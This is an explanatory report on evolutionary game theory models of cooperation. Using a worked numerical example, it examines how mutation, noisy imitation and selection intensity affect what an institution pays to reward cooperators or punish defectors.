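# How mutation, noisy imitation and selection intensity change cooperation in evolutionary models, and what they add to the cost of incentives

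## What do these models describe, and what does an incentive cost in them?

Evolutionary game theory studies how behaviours spread through a population. The biologist John Maynard Smith and George Price founded it in the 1970s. Like classical game theory, it gives each player a payoff, which is a number for how well the player does given what the others do. But it does not assume that players reason their way to the best choice. Each player has a strategy, and strategies with higher payoffs become more common.

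In *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, Traulsen and Hauert (2008) distinguish two readings of that process. In the genetic reading, successful individuals leave more offspring, who inherit their strategy. In the cultural reading, people imitate those who do better, so nobody has to reproduce or die. Research on incentives mostly uses the cultural reading, so the players are easiest to picture as people, firms or states that sometimes compare themselves with another player and switch strategies.

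Much of evolutionary game theory is about cooperation. Traulsen and Glynatsi (2023), in *The future of theoretical evolutionary game theory*, collected 7,758 publications from 1980 to 2021 and found that "cooperation" was the most common keyword, listed on roughly a fifth of them. Their everyday example is a shared flat that somebody has to clean. Without clear rules, everybody is tempted to leave it to the others. This is a social dilemma, a situation in which a group does best if all its members contribute but each member does best by not contributing. Traulsen and Hauert find social dilemmas in health care, pension plans, fisheries, climate policy and among meerkats standing guard.

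### Two games

The donation game reduces the dilemma to two players who meet once. A cooperator pays a cost c, and the other player receives a benefit b, which is larger than c. A defector pays nothing and gives nothing. One player's payoff is then:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | b − c | −c |
| Defect | b | 0 |

Defecting earns b instead of b − c against a cooperator, and 0 instead of −c against a defector. It saves exactly c in both cases, so it is always the better choice for the individual player. If both players defect, each gets 0, although each would have earned b − c if both had cooperated. The donation game is a special case of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which the saving from defection may depend on what the other player does.

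The public goods game extends the dilemma to a group of n players. Each player contributes either c or nothing to a common pool, which is multiplied by a factor r between 1 and n and then shared equally among all n players, including those who gave nothing. Because r is below n, a contributor gets back only rc/n of the c they put in, and so loses c(1 − r/n) whatever the others do. Yet if everyone contributes, each player gains (r − 1)c, which is positive because r is above 1. With five players, c = 1 and r = 3, a contributor gets back 0.6 and so loses 0.4 by contributing, but if all five contribute, each gains 2.

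For n = 2, the public goods game is equivalent to the donation game. Contributing gives the partner a benefit of rc/2 and has a net cost of c − rc/2, because the contributor also gets rc/2 back.

### The payoff gap in a population

Which behaviour spreads depends on average payoffs in the population. The standard assumption is a well-mixed population of N players, in which everyone is equally likely to interact with everyone else. The number of cooperators, i, then describes the population completely. From time to time, one player compares payoffs with another and may copy that player's strategy, and is more likely to do so the higher the other's payoff is.

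Consider the donation game from a cooperator's side. Among the N − 1 possible partners there are i − 1 other cooperators and N − i defectors, so the cooperator's average payoff is

Π_C(i) = [(i − 1)(b − c) + (N − i)(−c)] / (N − 1) = (i − 1)b/(N − 1) − c.

A defector has i cooperators among the possible partners, collects b from each of them and pays nothing:

Π_D(i) = ib/(N − 1).

Subtracting gives the payoff gap δ, a cooperator's average payoff minus a defector's:

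δ = Π_C(i) − Π_D(i) = −(c + b/(N − 1)).

In this formula, c is the cost of cooperating. The small term b/(N − 1) arises because players don't play against themselves, so a cooperator has one fewer cooperator to meet than a defector has and misses that share of the benefits. In a very large population this term vanishes and the gap is −c.

The number of cooperators has dropped out of the result. Cooperators trail defectors by the same amount when they are rare and when they are nearly everybody. Duong and Han (2021), in *Cost efficiency of institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in finite populations*, rely on this property for their exact cost formulas, and they show that the public goods game shares it. If chance decides who ends up in which group of n, the gap there is

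δ = −c(1 − r(N − n)/(n(N − 1))).

As N grows, this gap approaches −c(1 − r/n), the loss from contributing in a single group. In the five-player example above, the gap is −0.424 for a population of 101 and −0.4 in the limit.

In many social dilemmas, the payoff gap between defectors and cooperators changes with the composition of the population. *Cost Optimisation of Individual-Based Institutional Reward Incentives for Promoting Cooperation* (Duong, Durbac and Han, 2024) lists the general Prisoner's Dilemma, the collective-risk game and the snowdrift game, in which cooperators earn more than defectors at some compositions. In such games, an incentive that is just large enough at one composition can be too small or needlessly large at another. A constant gap therefore makes incentives easier to calculate than they would be in most real cases.

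### What the institution does, and what it pays

When the gap is negative, imitation tends to reduce the number of cooperators. The models add an institution outside the population that has its own budget and does not play the game. *Cost-effective external interference for promoting the evolution of cooperation* (Han and Tran-Thanh, 2018) gives as examples the United Nations or the European Union funding political parties that adopt a preferred policy, and a wildlife organisation such as the WWF managing a region's species.

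The institution uses one of two incentives. It either rewards every cooperator, which raises each cooperator's payoff by θ, or punishes every defector, which lowers each defector's payoff by θ, where θ is the incentive size. (Punishment by fellow players is a separate problem, since the punishers pay for it out of their own payoffs.) Duong and colleagues explicitly assume, as the rest of this literature tends to, that the institution knows how many cooperators there are. It must also be able to identify them to reward or punish the right people, but the models don't include a cost for doing this.

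The institution's cost of changing a person's payoff by θ depends on how efficient the incentive is. Duong and Han set the efficiency to 1, so the change costs θ. *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) lets the efficiency vary, so spending θ can change a payoff by more or less than θ.

With a reward in force, a cooperator's lead over a defector is (Π_C + θ) − Π_D. With a punishment in force it is Π_C − (Π_D − θ). Both come to the same net advantage:

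g = θ + δ.

Cooperators earn more than defectors whenever g is positive, meaning the incentive is larger than the payoff advantage defectors would have without it. Since players in these models respond only to differences in payoff, a reward and a punishment of equal size have the same effect on the population.

In a population with i cooperators, rewarding the cooperators costs iθ and punishing the defectors costs (N − i)θ. This cost is incurred at every update step, when one player gets the chance to switch strategy. Duong and Han call it the cost per generation, but their formula for the total counts it once for every step the population spends at a given composition. A generation of N update steps, enough for each individual to reconsider once on average, therefore includes N such costs. Chen, Sasaki and colleagues (2015), in *First carrot, then stick*, borrow an illustration from Pamela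 Oliver. If an arts fund needs contributions from only 5% of the population, it can cheaply print the donors' names in a programme, while punishing the other 95% would be a waste of effort.

### A running example

Take a population of N = 101 playing the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1. Duong and Han use the same benefit and cost in several of their numerical illustrations, and N = 101 makes N − 1 a round hundred. The payoff gap is

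δ = −(1 + 2/100) = −1.02.

An institution therefore needs an incentive above 1.02 to give cooperators an advantage. If it chooses θ = 1.52, their net advantage is g = 0.5.

With 50 cooperators in the population, a cooperator earns −0.02 on average and a defector earns 1.00. Rewards lift the cooperator to 1.50 and leave the defector at 1.00. Punishments leave the cooperator at −0.02 and push the defector down to −0.52. The lead is 0.5 either way. The bill at each update step depends on how many cooperators there are:

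| Cooperators (i) | Rewarding them all | Punishing all defectors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.52 | 152.00 |
| 25 | 38.00 | 115.52 |
| 50 | 76.00 | 77.52 |
| 75 | 114.00 | 39.52 |
| 100 | 152.00 | 1.52 |
| 101 | 153.52 | 0 |

Rewards are cheap while cooperators are scarce and expensive once they have won. For punishment it is the reverse.

These figures cover only the institution's spending. Nguyen and colleagues argue for a wider measure, social welfare, which they define as the total payoff of the population minus what the institution spends. By that measure, rewards and punishments differ greatly even at 50 cooperators, where they cost the institution nearly the same amount. Without any incentive, the population's payoffs sum to 50. Rewards add 76 to the payoffs and cost the institution 76, so welfare stays at 50. Punishments take 77.52 from the defectors and cost the institution another 77.52,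 so welfare falls to about −105. Most studies of incentive costs nevertheless count only the institution's spending.

### Getting to cooperation and staying there

So far nothing has been random except who meets whom, and averaging took care of that. Stochastic models add three further sources of chance:

- Mutation is a spontaneous change of strategy: with probability µ, an individual due to update switches without imitating anybody.
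- Noisy imitation means that players sometimes copy somebody who is doing worse, and they do so more often when the intensity of selection β, the weight that payoffs carry in the decision to copy, is low.
- In a finite population, luck in who happens to copy whom can wipe out the better-paid strategy or carry the worse-paid one to victory.

Mutation, noisy imitation and selection intensity change how long the population stays in each row of the cost table, and so how often the institution has to pay the amount in that row. They don't change the amounts themselves.

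The transition cost is what an institution spends once to move a population from defection to cooperation. The maintenance cost is what it spends per generation to keep the population cooperative. Over enough generations, even a low maintenance cost adds up to more than the transition cost. If one defector is present on average, an institution that punishes defectors pays 1.52 per update step, or 153.52 per generation of 101 steps. An institution that instead keeps rewarding the 100 cooperators pays 152 per step, or 15,352 per generation.

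In a deterministic model, the maintenance cost can be zero. Duong and Han point out that once defectors have disappeared from such a model, nothing changes any more, and the institution has no further reason to intervene. Even rewards can stop, because nobody is left to copy defection from. With mutation, somebody eventually defects spontaneously. If the institution has withdrawn its incentive, that person has the full lead of 1.02, and others begin to follow. Han and Tran-Thanh conclude that an institution has to intervene repeatedly to sustain cooperation. Deterministic analyses may therefore understate the cost of incentives, because they may correctly calculate the cost of reaching cooperation but leave out the cost of maintaining it.

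Chen and colleagues made a similar distinction in a deterministic model of the public goods game. They calculated separately the cost of establishing full cooperation among defectors and the cost of recovering it after a single defector has appeared. For recovery, punishing cost less than rewarding, because an institution seldom has to punish when nearly everybody cooperates. However, their recovery cost covers only one recovery. Calculating a maintenance cost also requires knowing how often recovery is needed, which a model without mutation does not specify.

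Published totals sometimes combine the cost of establishing cooperation with the cost of defending it. Duong and Han's expected total cost does this by giving equal weight to two starting points, a lone cooperator among defectors and a lone defector among cooperators. Duong and colleagues also calculate the cost from the lone cooperator only, which is closer to a pure transition cost.

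## What do deterministic models say incentives cost?

Mathematical work on the cost of incentives follows two lines, as Duong and colleagues describe it. One tracks a finite population step by step, with chance at every step. The other, which is simpler, treats the population as infinitely large. Good and bad luck in who copies whom then cancel out, and the share of cooperators, x, follows a fixed path. The standard equation for that path is the replicator equation. With two strategies and an incentive in force, it is

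dx/dt = x(1 − x)(θ + δ) = x(1 − x)g.

The left side is the speed at which the share of cooperators changes. The factor x(1 − x) appears because people can switch strategies by imitation only when a cooperator and a defector compare payoffs. Such comparisons are most common in an evenly split population and never happen in a uniform one. The net advantage g determines which strategy gains from them, and how fast. The unit of time depends on how often people compare payoffs, so only relative durations matter. The equation has no term for mutation.

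The population stops changing at x = 0 and x = 1 because there is only one strategy to copy. To see which of these states the population moves towards, suppose a small share y of defectors remains among cooperators. Then y changes at a rate of about −gy. Without an incentive, g equals δ, which is negative, so defectors multiply. Once θ exceeds −δ, g is positive and their share shrinks. Cooperation then spreads towards 100% from any starting point that includes some cooperators.

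The ratio of cooperators to defectors grows exponentially at rate g:

x/(1 − x) = [x₀/(1 − x₀)]·e^(gt),

where x₀ is the starting share. In the running example g is 0.5. (An infinite population would have a gap of −1 instead of −1.02, but keeping the finite figure makes the numbers comparable.) Cooperation takes 9.2 units of time to rise from 50% to 99%, and another 4.6 to reach 99.9%. Each further tenfold cut in the number of defectors takes 4.6 units again, so the population gets ever closer to 100% without quite arriving.

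### The cheapest route to a target

In *Exploring optimal institutional incentives for public cooperation*, Wang, Chen and Szolnoki (2019) used this equation to find the cheapest way to promote cooperation. Earlier studies, including Chen and colleagues' study of carrots and sticks, had fixed the institution's spending per person in advance. Wang and colleagues let it vary as cooperation spreads, which makes this a problem in optimal control, the mathematics of steering a changing system at the lowest cost.

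Their players meet in groups of n for a public goods game. The institution assigns a budget B to every group and divides it equally, either as rewards among the group's cooperators or as punishments among its defectors. A lone cooperator therefore receives the whole budget, while five cooperators get a fifth each. Averaged over all groups, the incentive per person is

- θ = B[1 − (1 − x)ⁿ]/(nx) for rewards,
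- θ = B(1 − xⁿ)/(n(1 − x)) for punishments.

The institution has to raise cooperation from x₀ to a target below or equal to 100%, and it has no deadline. It minimises

J = ∫ (B²/2) dt,

added up from the start until the population reaches the target.

Because of the square, J is not an amount of money, but the model needs the square or something similar. If the institution paid θ per person, the total for the journey would be proportional to θ/(θ + δ). In the running example that ratio is 3.04 at θ = 1.52, 2 at θ = 2.04 and 1.11 at θ = 10.2. The total keeps falling as θ rises because the journey shortens proportionally more than the rate of spending grows, so the cheapest policy would be an infinitely large incentive applied for an instant. Squaring rules this out by penalizing short bursts of heavy spending. However, it is an assumption about the institution's finances and does not follow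 from the game.

To find the best budget, Wang and colleagues use the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation, a standard tool of optimal control. Let V(x) be the smallest J that the institution still has to incur when the share of cooperators is x. Since there is no deadline, V depends on x alone and not on the time. The equation is then

min over B of [B²/2 + V′(x)·x(1 − x)(θ + δ)] = 0.

The first term is the current cost. The second is the rate at which the remaining cost changes, which is negative while cooperation is spreading because the population is getting closer to the target. The two terms cancel exactly under the best budget, but under any other budget the current cost exceeds the reduction in the remaining cost.

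The solution takes only a few lines in the notation used here. At a given x, the incentive is proportional to the budget, so write θ = hB. Setting the derivative with respect to B to zero gives V′(x)·x(1 − x) = −B/h. Putting this back into the equation gives

B²/2 − (B/h)(hB + δ) = 0.

One solution is B = 0, which never gets the population to the target. The other is hB = −2δ, or

θ = −2δ.

The best incentive is thus twice the payoff gap at every composition, for rewards and punishments alike, because h has dropped out. The budget that each group needs is −2δ·nx/(1 − (1 − x)ⁿ) for rewards but −2δ·n(1 − x)/(1 − xⁿ) for punishments. In the running example, the best incentive would be 2.04. Choosing 1.52 instead makes J about 13% higher.

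Wang and colleagues illustrate the result with five players, r = 3 and c = 1, so the gap is −0.4 and the best incentive is 0.8. Raising cooperation from 50% to 99% gives J = 68.57 with rewards and 7.79 with punishments. The population follows the same path in both cases and takes 11.5 units of time. Both policies start with a budget of 2.06 per group, but the reward budget rises to 3.96 as more cooperators share it, while the punishment budget falls to 0.82.

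Squaring the budgets exaggerates this difference. By the end of the journey the reward budget is nearly five times the punishment budget, so it counts more than 23 times as much in J. Without squaring, the budgets add up to about 39 for rewards and 13 for punishments, which makes punishment cheaper by a factor of three instead of nearly nine.

Wang and colleagues also tried a constant budget and one that shrinks in proportion to the share of defectors. Both reached the target at a higher cost J, but the cheapest punishment schedule raised cooperation more slowly at first than either alternative.

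### Mixed incentives and networks

Later papers apply the same method to other settings. *Optimally combined incentive for cooperation among interacting agents in population games* (Wang, Cao and Chen, 2023) studies a donation game in which the institution rewards cooperators and punishes defectors at the same time. The institution pays for each person rewarded or punished, as in the cost table for the running example. The players respond only to the sum of the reward and the punishment, and the best sum is 2c, again twice the gap.

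How the institution should divide this sum between rewards and punishments depends on the starting and target levels of cooperation. Punishment alone is cheapest for raising cooperation from 50% to 99%. From 1% to 99%, an equal mixture gives a J 36% lower than either incentive alone. Spending on an equal mixture stays constant as cooperation rises, whereas spending on rewards alone rises from almost nothing to its maximum and spending on punishment alone falls from its maximum to almost nothing. J penalises this unevenness because it squares spending. Without the squaring, every fixed mixture would cost the same from 1% to 99%, so the saving depends on how the institution values a steady budget.

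The incentive needed for cooperation can be smaller in a network, where people interact only with their neighbours. *Optimization of institutional incentives for cooperation in structured populations* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compares four rules by which strategies spread in a network where everyone has k neighbours. If a person compares payoffs with a random neighbour, the incentive per interaction must exceed c, as in a well-mixed population. If a random person dies and the neighbours compete to fill the vacant place, the incentive need only exceed c − b/k. With b = 2, c = 1 and four neighbours, the minimum is 0.5 instead of 1. Under all four rules, the best incentive is constant and twice the minimum.

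In the same paper, punishing costs less than rewarding if the initial share of cooperators is larger than the share of defectors that the target allows. For a target of 99% cooperation, punishing costs less from any start above 1%. Below that, rewarding costs less, because the institution has few cooperators to reward during more of the way to the target. *Decentralized Incentives for General Well-Being in Networked Public Goods Game* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) also finds that rewards are cheaper below a threshold of initial cooperation and punishments are cheaper above it.

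Two papers relax other assumptions. In *Node-Wise Dynamic Optimal Control for Evolutionary Games on General Multilayer Networks*, Aurachman and Punzo (2026) let people cooperate to different degrees and be influenced by different neighbours from those they play with. The best policy then varies from person to person, and can reward one while punishing another. For a well-mixed population, they again obtain twice the payoff gap, even in games where the gap changes with the population's composition. In *Efficiency of cooperation incentives in evolutionary population games under payoff-observation errors*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) add mistakes in how players see each other's payoffs, but keep a deterministic equation and a fixed target.

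### What happens after the target

In all of these calculations, J measures a transition cost, in the sense used earlier. It counts costs only "up to a set level of cooperation", as Wang and colleagues put it in their paper on networks, however long it takes to reach that level.

The running example shows what this leaves out. Suppose the institution pays 1.52 for each person it rewards or punishes, without any squaring. Starting from x₀, the cost of reaching a share x₁ is (θ/g)·ln[(1 − x₀)/(1 − x₁)] for rewards and (θ/g)·ln(x₁/x₀) for punishments. From a start of 50%, that comes to the following amounts per member of the population:

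| Target | Rewarding | Punishing |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4.9 | 1.8 |
| 99% | 11.9 | 2.1 |
| 99.9% | 18.9 | 2.1 |
| Approaching 100% | no limit | 2.1 |

An institution can keep a punishment policy in force indefinitely at almost no extra cost, but a continuing reward policy requires it to pay 1.52 to nearly everybody per unit of time. The cost formulas of Wang, Cao and Chen have the same pattern, despite the squaring. As the target approaches 100%, the cost of rewarding grows without limit, while the cost of punishing levels off. The 2019 model is an exception because the institution also sets aside a punishment budget for groups with no defectors, so its spending settles at 0.8 per group in the five-player example instead of falling to zero.

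The institution could save money by withdrawing the incentive at its target only if that target were exactly 100% cooperation. If it withdrew the incentive at 99%, the remaining defectors would regain their full payoff advantage and cooperation would start to fall. Under the best incentive, cooperators have a net advantage of −δ, and after its withdrawal they have a disadvantage of the same size, so cooperation falls as fast as it rose. In the five-player example, it would be back at 50% after another 11.5 units of time. The cost of reaching 99% therefore doesn't include the cost of staying there, even without mutation.

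Duong and Han raise a different objection, that the total in the 2019 analysis omits what the institution must keep spending once mutation brings defectors back.

The objection matters when somebody reads Wang and colleagues' solution as the full cost of a cooperative population. It does not affect the solution to their own problem, which was to reach a target at the lowest cost. How much it matters depends on the policy. If the institution pays for each person it punishes, the deterministic maintenance cost is zero, which is too low if there is any mutation. If rewards are permanent, the maintenance cost is already close to its maximum, and a few mutants hardly change it. If rewards are temporary, mutation forces the institution to bring them back.

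### Mutation and chance are separate omissions

Duong and Han list mutation and "non-deterministic behavioural update" among the stochastic effects that the 2019 model leaves out. A model can include either without the other, and the two affect different parts of the cost.

Deterministic models can include mutation. If the mutation rate is 1% and the population is infinite, exactly 1% of the people due to update switch spontaneously, and an extra term in the equation can represent them. *Upstream reciprocity versus downstream reciprocity* (2026) contains an example, known as the replicator–mutator equation.

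Deterministic models can also include noisy imitation, because when many people make independent mistakes about whom to copy, the mistakes average out. In these models, a lower intensity of selection slows the spread of the strategy with the higher payoff but doesn't reverse it. In the network model of Wang and colleagues, which assumes weak selection, halving the intensity of selection doubles the time the transition takes and therefore doubles the transition cost J.

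Deterministic equations cannot represent chance in a finite population. Suppose the running example's 101 players include one cooperator and there is no mutation. The replicator equation predicts that cooperation will spread, since g is 0.5. In the finite population, however, the lone cooperator may copy a defector before anyone copies the cooperator, which leaves the institution with nobody to reward. Chance can therefore change the transition cost or prevent the transition. It cannot create a maintenance cost once everyone cooperates, because without mutation there is no defector to copy. If mutation does produce a defector, chance affects how long that defector lasts and how many others become defectors, and therefore how much the institution has to spend.

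## How does the intensity of selection turn payoffs into behaviour?

How strongly people respond to payoffs affects how long a defector lasts among cooperators and how many others start defecting too. A model of a finite population needs an exact rule for this response. Duong and Han, like many others in the field, use the Fermi rule, whose only parameter is the intensity of selection, β.

### The Fermi rule

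At each update step, chance picks two players. One of them, A, may switch strategy, and the other, B, serves as the role model. A copies B with probability

1/(1 + exp(−β(Π_B − Π_A))),

where Π_A and Π_B are their average payoffs, including any incentive. The rule takes B's lead over A, multiplies it by β and converts the product into a probability along an S-shaped curve. If the payoffs are equal, the probability is 1/2. A lead for B pushes it towards 1 and a deficit pushes it towards 0, but at any finite β it reaches neither, so imitation remains noisy. The curve comes from statistical physics, where β corresponds to the inverse of temperature. A low β is like a high temperature, at which random motion dominates.

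In the running example, with the incentive in force, the rule gives these probabilities when a cooperator and a defector compare payoffs:

| β | A defector copies a cooperator | A cooperator copies a defector | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| 0.1 | 51.2% | 48.8% | 1.05 |
| 1 | 62.2% | 37.8% | 1.65 |
| 10 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 148 |

At β = 0.1 the players choose almost at random. Even at β = 1, cooperators switch to the less profitable strategy in more than a third of the comparisons where they could. The ratio in the last column is exp(βg), where g is the net advantage of 0.5.

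*Fixation times in evolutionary games under weak selection* (Altrock and Traulsen, 2008) points out that multiplying all payoffs, including the incentive, by a factor k has the same effect as multiplying β by k. Adding the same amount to every payoff has no effect. A value of β can therefore be interpreted only with the unit of payoff. If a model counts payoffs in cents instead of euros, β = 0.1 becomes β = 0.001 and behaviour stays the same. Estimates of β from experiments also depend on the unit of payoff.

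Some papers also sum a player's payoffs over all interactions instead of averaging them. *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation* (Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco, 2006) does this for a Prisoner's Dilemma in a population of 20 players. The game is the running example's donation game with 2 added to every payoff. Each player meets 19 others, so the paper's β of 0.01 is equivalent to a β of 0.19 with average payoffs.

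### The Moran process

The Moran process, which Patrick Moran proposed in 1958, fits the genetic interpretation of these models, in which offspring inherit their parent's strategy. At each step, one individual reproduces, with a probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a randomly chosen individual. Each individual thus competes with the whole population, whereas the Fermi rule compares only two players at a time.

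The simplest version sets fitness to 1 − β + βΠ. This limits β, because fitness cannot be negative. Without an incentive, a lone cooperator in the running example earns −1 and has a fitness of 1 − 2β, so β cannot exceed 0.5. Setting fitness to exp(βΠ) removes the limit. A cooperator is then exp(βg) times as likely to reproduce as a defector, the same ratio as under the Fermi rule. *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games* (2024) notes that a player who chooses between two strategies in proportion to their exponential fitness follows the Fermi rule exactly.

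The choice between linear and exponential fitness hardly matters when selection is weak, but it does matter at higher intensities. *Intriguing effects of selection intensity on the evolution of prosocial behaviors* shows that, at those intensities, only one way of converting payoffs into fitness satisfies a few natural assumptions.

### From single steps to a takeover

With i cooperators among N players, the probability that their number rises by one at the next update step is

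(i/N) · ((N − i)/N) · 1/(1 + exp(−βg)).

The product of the first two factors is the probability that a defector gets the chance to switch and has a cooperator as its role model. The third factor is the probability, given by the Fermi rule, that the defector then copies the cooperator. The probability that the number of cooperators falls by one has the same first two factors, but the sign of βg changes in the third. With 50 cooperators and β = 1, the number of cooperators has a 15.6% chance of rising, a 9.4% chance of falling and a 75% chance of staying the same.

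Without mutation, these steps continue until only one strategy remains. The fixation probability is the chance that a single mutant's strategy takes over the whole population. Traulsen and Hauert derive it from the ratio of steps down to steps up, and the derivation is short when the payoff gap is constant.

Suppose that j defectors remain among cooperators, and let φ_j be the probability that defectors eventually take over. Then φ_0 = 0 and φ_N = 1. Their number is γ = exp(βg) times as likely to fall as to rise. Steps that change nothing only cost time, so

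φ_j = (γφ_{j−1} + φ_{j+1})/(γ + 1).

Rearranging gives

φ_{j+1} − φ_j = γ(φ_j − φ_{j−1}).

Each additional defector thus raises the defectors' chances by γ times as much as the one before. The first raises them by φ_1, the second by γφ_1, the third by γ²φ_1 and so on. All N increases together must take the probability from 0 to 1:

φ_1(1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^(N−1)) = 1.

The sum in brackets is a geometric series, so a lone defector takes over with probability

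φ_1 = (γ − 1)/(γ^N − 1).

For a lone cooperator among defectors, γ becomes 1/γ, which gives (1 − 1/γ)/(1 − 1/γ^N). If the payoff gap varies with the population's composition, γ has a different value at each composition, and products of these values replace the powers.

The running example gives the following fixation probabilities with the incentive (g = 0.5) and without it (a gap of −1.02):

| β | Lone defector, with incentive | Lone cooperator, with incentive | Lone defector, without | Lone cooperator, without |
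|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| 0.01 | 0.0076 | 0.0126 | 0.0158 | 0.0057 |
| 0.1 | 0.00033 | 0.049 | 0.097 | 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 8 × 10⁻²³ | 0.39 | 0.64 | 3 × 10⁻⁴⁵ |

The row for β = 0 describes neutral drift, in which the make-up of the population changes by chance alone. Payoffs have no influence, so each of the 101 players has the same 1/101 chance of being the one whose strategy spreads to everyone. More generally, i cooperators in a population of N take over with probability i/N. Altrock and Traulsen also give formulas for how long drift takes. When one of the 101 players starts as a mutant, one strategy disappears after 1,048 update steps on average, or about ten generations. It is usually the mutant's, but when the mutant does take over, the process lasts 20,200 steps on average, or 200 generations. Both times are half as long in the Moran process,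 because under the Fermi rule a neutral player copies the role model only half the time.

Small biases in individual choices add up. At β = 0.1, a defector copies a cooperator only 5% more readily than a cooperator copies a defector. Yet a lone defector is 30 times less likely to take over than under drift, because defectors have to win 100 more comparisons than they lose, with the odds slightly against them each time. With the incentive, a lone cooperator is γ^(N−1) = exp(50β) times as likely to take over as a lone defector, which is 1.6 times at β = 0.01 and 148 times at β = 0.1.

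Even with the incentive, the lone cooperator loses about three times out of five at β = 1, usually within the first few switches, so an institution that starts with a single cooperator may have to wait through several failed attempts. Ten cooperators do much better, taking over with probability 99.3% at β = 1 and 40% at β = 0.1.

The table also shows that the incentive cuts a lone defector's chances from 64% to practically nothing at β = 1, but only halves them at β = 0.01. Unless β = 0, a larger incentive can compensate for weaker selection, because β and g affect the fixation probabilities only through their product. Duong and Han's remark that incentives make little difference under weak selection, however strong they are, is therefore strictly true only at β = 0. At β = 0.01, the institution would need g = 5, and thus an incentive of 6.02, to match what an incentive of 1.52 achieves at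 β = 0.1.

### What weak selection is good for

Exact formulas are rarely this simple. If the payoff gap varies with the population's composition, the fixation probability becomes a long sum that is hard to interpret. Theorists therefore often study the weak selection limit, in which β approaches zero and payoffs add only a small correction to neutral drift. For a constant gap, a lone cooperator's fixation probability is then

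1/N + βg(N − 1)/(2N),

and for a lone defector the plus becomes a minus.

*Universality of weak selection* (Wu, Altrock and colleagues, 2010) shows that this approximation holds for nearly any imitation rule in which players with equal payoffs sometimes copy each other and a slightly higher payoff makes a player slightly more likely to be copied. Changing the rule, or switching to the Moran process, only rescales β. There are exceptions, such as rules under which players never copy somebody who is doing worse. These rules have no weak selection limit, because the number of players with the better strategy can only rise.

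The best-known result of this approach is the one-third law. Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues introduced it in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations* (2004) for games in which each of two strategies does best against itself. Let A earn a against A and b against B, while B earns c against A and d against B, with a > c and d > b. (Here b and c are general payoffs, not the benefit and cost of the donation game.) In an infinite population, A spreads only if its share already exceeds the threshold

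x* = (d − b)/(a − b − c + d).

A single A player is always below the threshold x* in a large population, so the replicator equation predicts that A will disappear. In a finite population, A can cross the threshold by chance. Nowak and colleagues prove that, in a large population under weak selection, a single A player takes over with a probability above 1/N if x* is below 1/3. Selection then favours A replacing B.

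Traulsen and Hauert give an intuitive reason for the fraction. During an invasion, an A player meets other A players about a third of the time and B players two thirds of the time. A does better on average if a + 2b > c + 2d, which rearranges to x* < 1/3.

Nowak and colleagues apply the law to a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma between players who always defect and players who use tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then repeating their partner's last move. With payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 5 for defecting against a cooperator and 0 for cooperating with a defector, the threshold is 1/(2n − 3), where n is the average number of rounds. Selection therefore favours tit-for-tat in a large population if the game lasts more than three rounds on average. In a population of four, the average must exceed 6.75 rounds, because helping one of only three competitors is a serious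 disadvantage. In the donation game, the gap is constant, so there is no threshold and the condition is that g is positive.

The weak-selection approximation requires Nβ times the payoff gap to be small, which is much stricter than requiring people to be nearly indifferent to payoffs. At β = 0.01, it gives the lone cooperator in the running example a 0.0124 probability of taking over, close to the exact 0.0126. At β = 0.1, it gives the lone defector −0.015, which is impossible for a probability. Individuals still choose almost at random at that intensity, but in a population of 101 selection is no longer weak. Traulsen and colleagues call β = 0.01 very weak in their game with 20 players, but by their formula ten cooperators in that game take over with a probability of only 11%, against 50% under drift.

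This matters especially for results about large populations. Sample and Allen (2016), in *The limits of weak selection and large population size*, compare two orders of taking the limits. If β goes to zero before the population grows, a mutant with a small constant advantage s takes over with probability 1/N + s/2. If the population grows first, the probability is s. In the running example, s is about βg, and the table shows both cases. The first formula works for the lone cooperator at β = 0.01. The second is better at β = 0.1, where it gives 0.05 and the exact value is 0.049.

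The one-third law holds only in the first case. In the second, the probability that a single A player's strategy takes over falls faster than a neutral mutant's 1/N as the population grows, even if x* is below 1/3. However, the order of the limits does not affect which strategy is more likely to replace the other. In both cases, A has the higher fixation probability if a + b > c + d, or equivalently if x* is below 1/2. Game theorists then call A risk-dominant, meaning that an A player earns more than a B player when half the population uses each strategy.

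### What strong selection is good for

In the strong selection limit, β grows without bound and the Fermi curve becomes a step. Players always copy somebody who is doing better and never copy somebody who is doing worse, so only the order of the payoffs matters. If g is positive, a lone cooperator always takes over and a lone defector never does.

Traulsen and colleagues call the process "semi-deterministic" because selection fixes the direction of change while chance still determines its speed. In the running example, a lone defector is certain to switch back, but only once it is chosen to update with a cooperator as its role model. This takes 102 steps on average, or about one generation.

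The strong-selection limit is useful for finding the threshold an incentive must exceed to change behaviour, which is 1.02 in the running example. It is less reliable for deciding how large the incentive should be. At β = 10, which looks strong, an incentive of 1.52 gives a lone cooperator a 99.3% probability of taking over. An incentive of 1.03 also gives cooperators the higher payoff, but the probability is only 9.5%. As with weak selection, the accuracy of the approximation depends on the product βg. Duong and Han also derive the institution's expected cost in both limits.

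If the payoff gap changes sign, stronger selection does not necessarily help either strategy take over quickly. In the snowdrift game, cooperators earn more than defectors when they are rare and less when they are common. Selection therefore pulls the population back towards a mixture, and the time until one strategy disappears can become extremely long. Traulsen and colleagues calculate that, with 20 players and any start between 25% and 75% cooperators, cooperation eventually takes over with a probability of about 15% at one selection intensity and about 2% at twice that intensity.

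### When the ranking of strategies changes

Many papers derive a result under weak selection and suggest that it also holds under stronger selection. Wu, García and colleagues examined when this is justified in *Extrapolating Weak Selection in Evolutionary Games* (2013). They assumed that mutations are rare, ranked strategies by how common each is in the long run, and checked whether the ranking changes as β rises.

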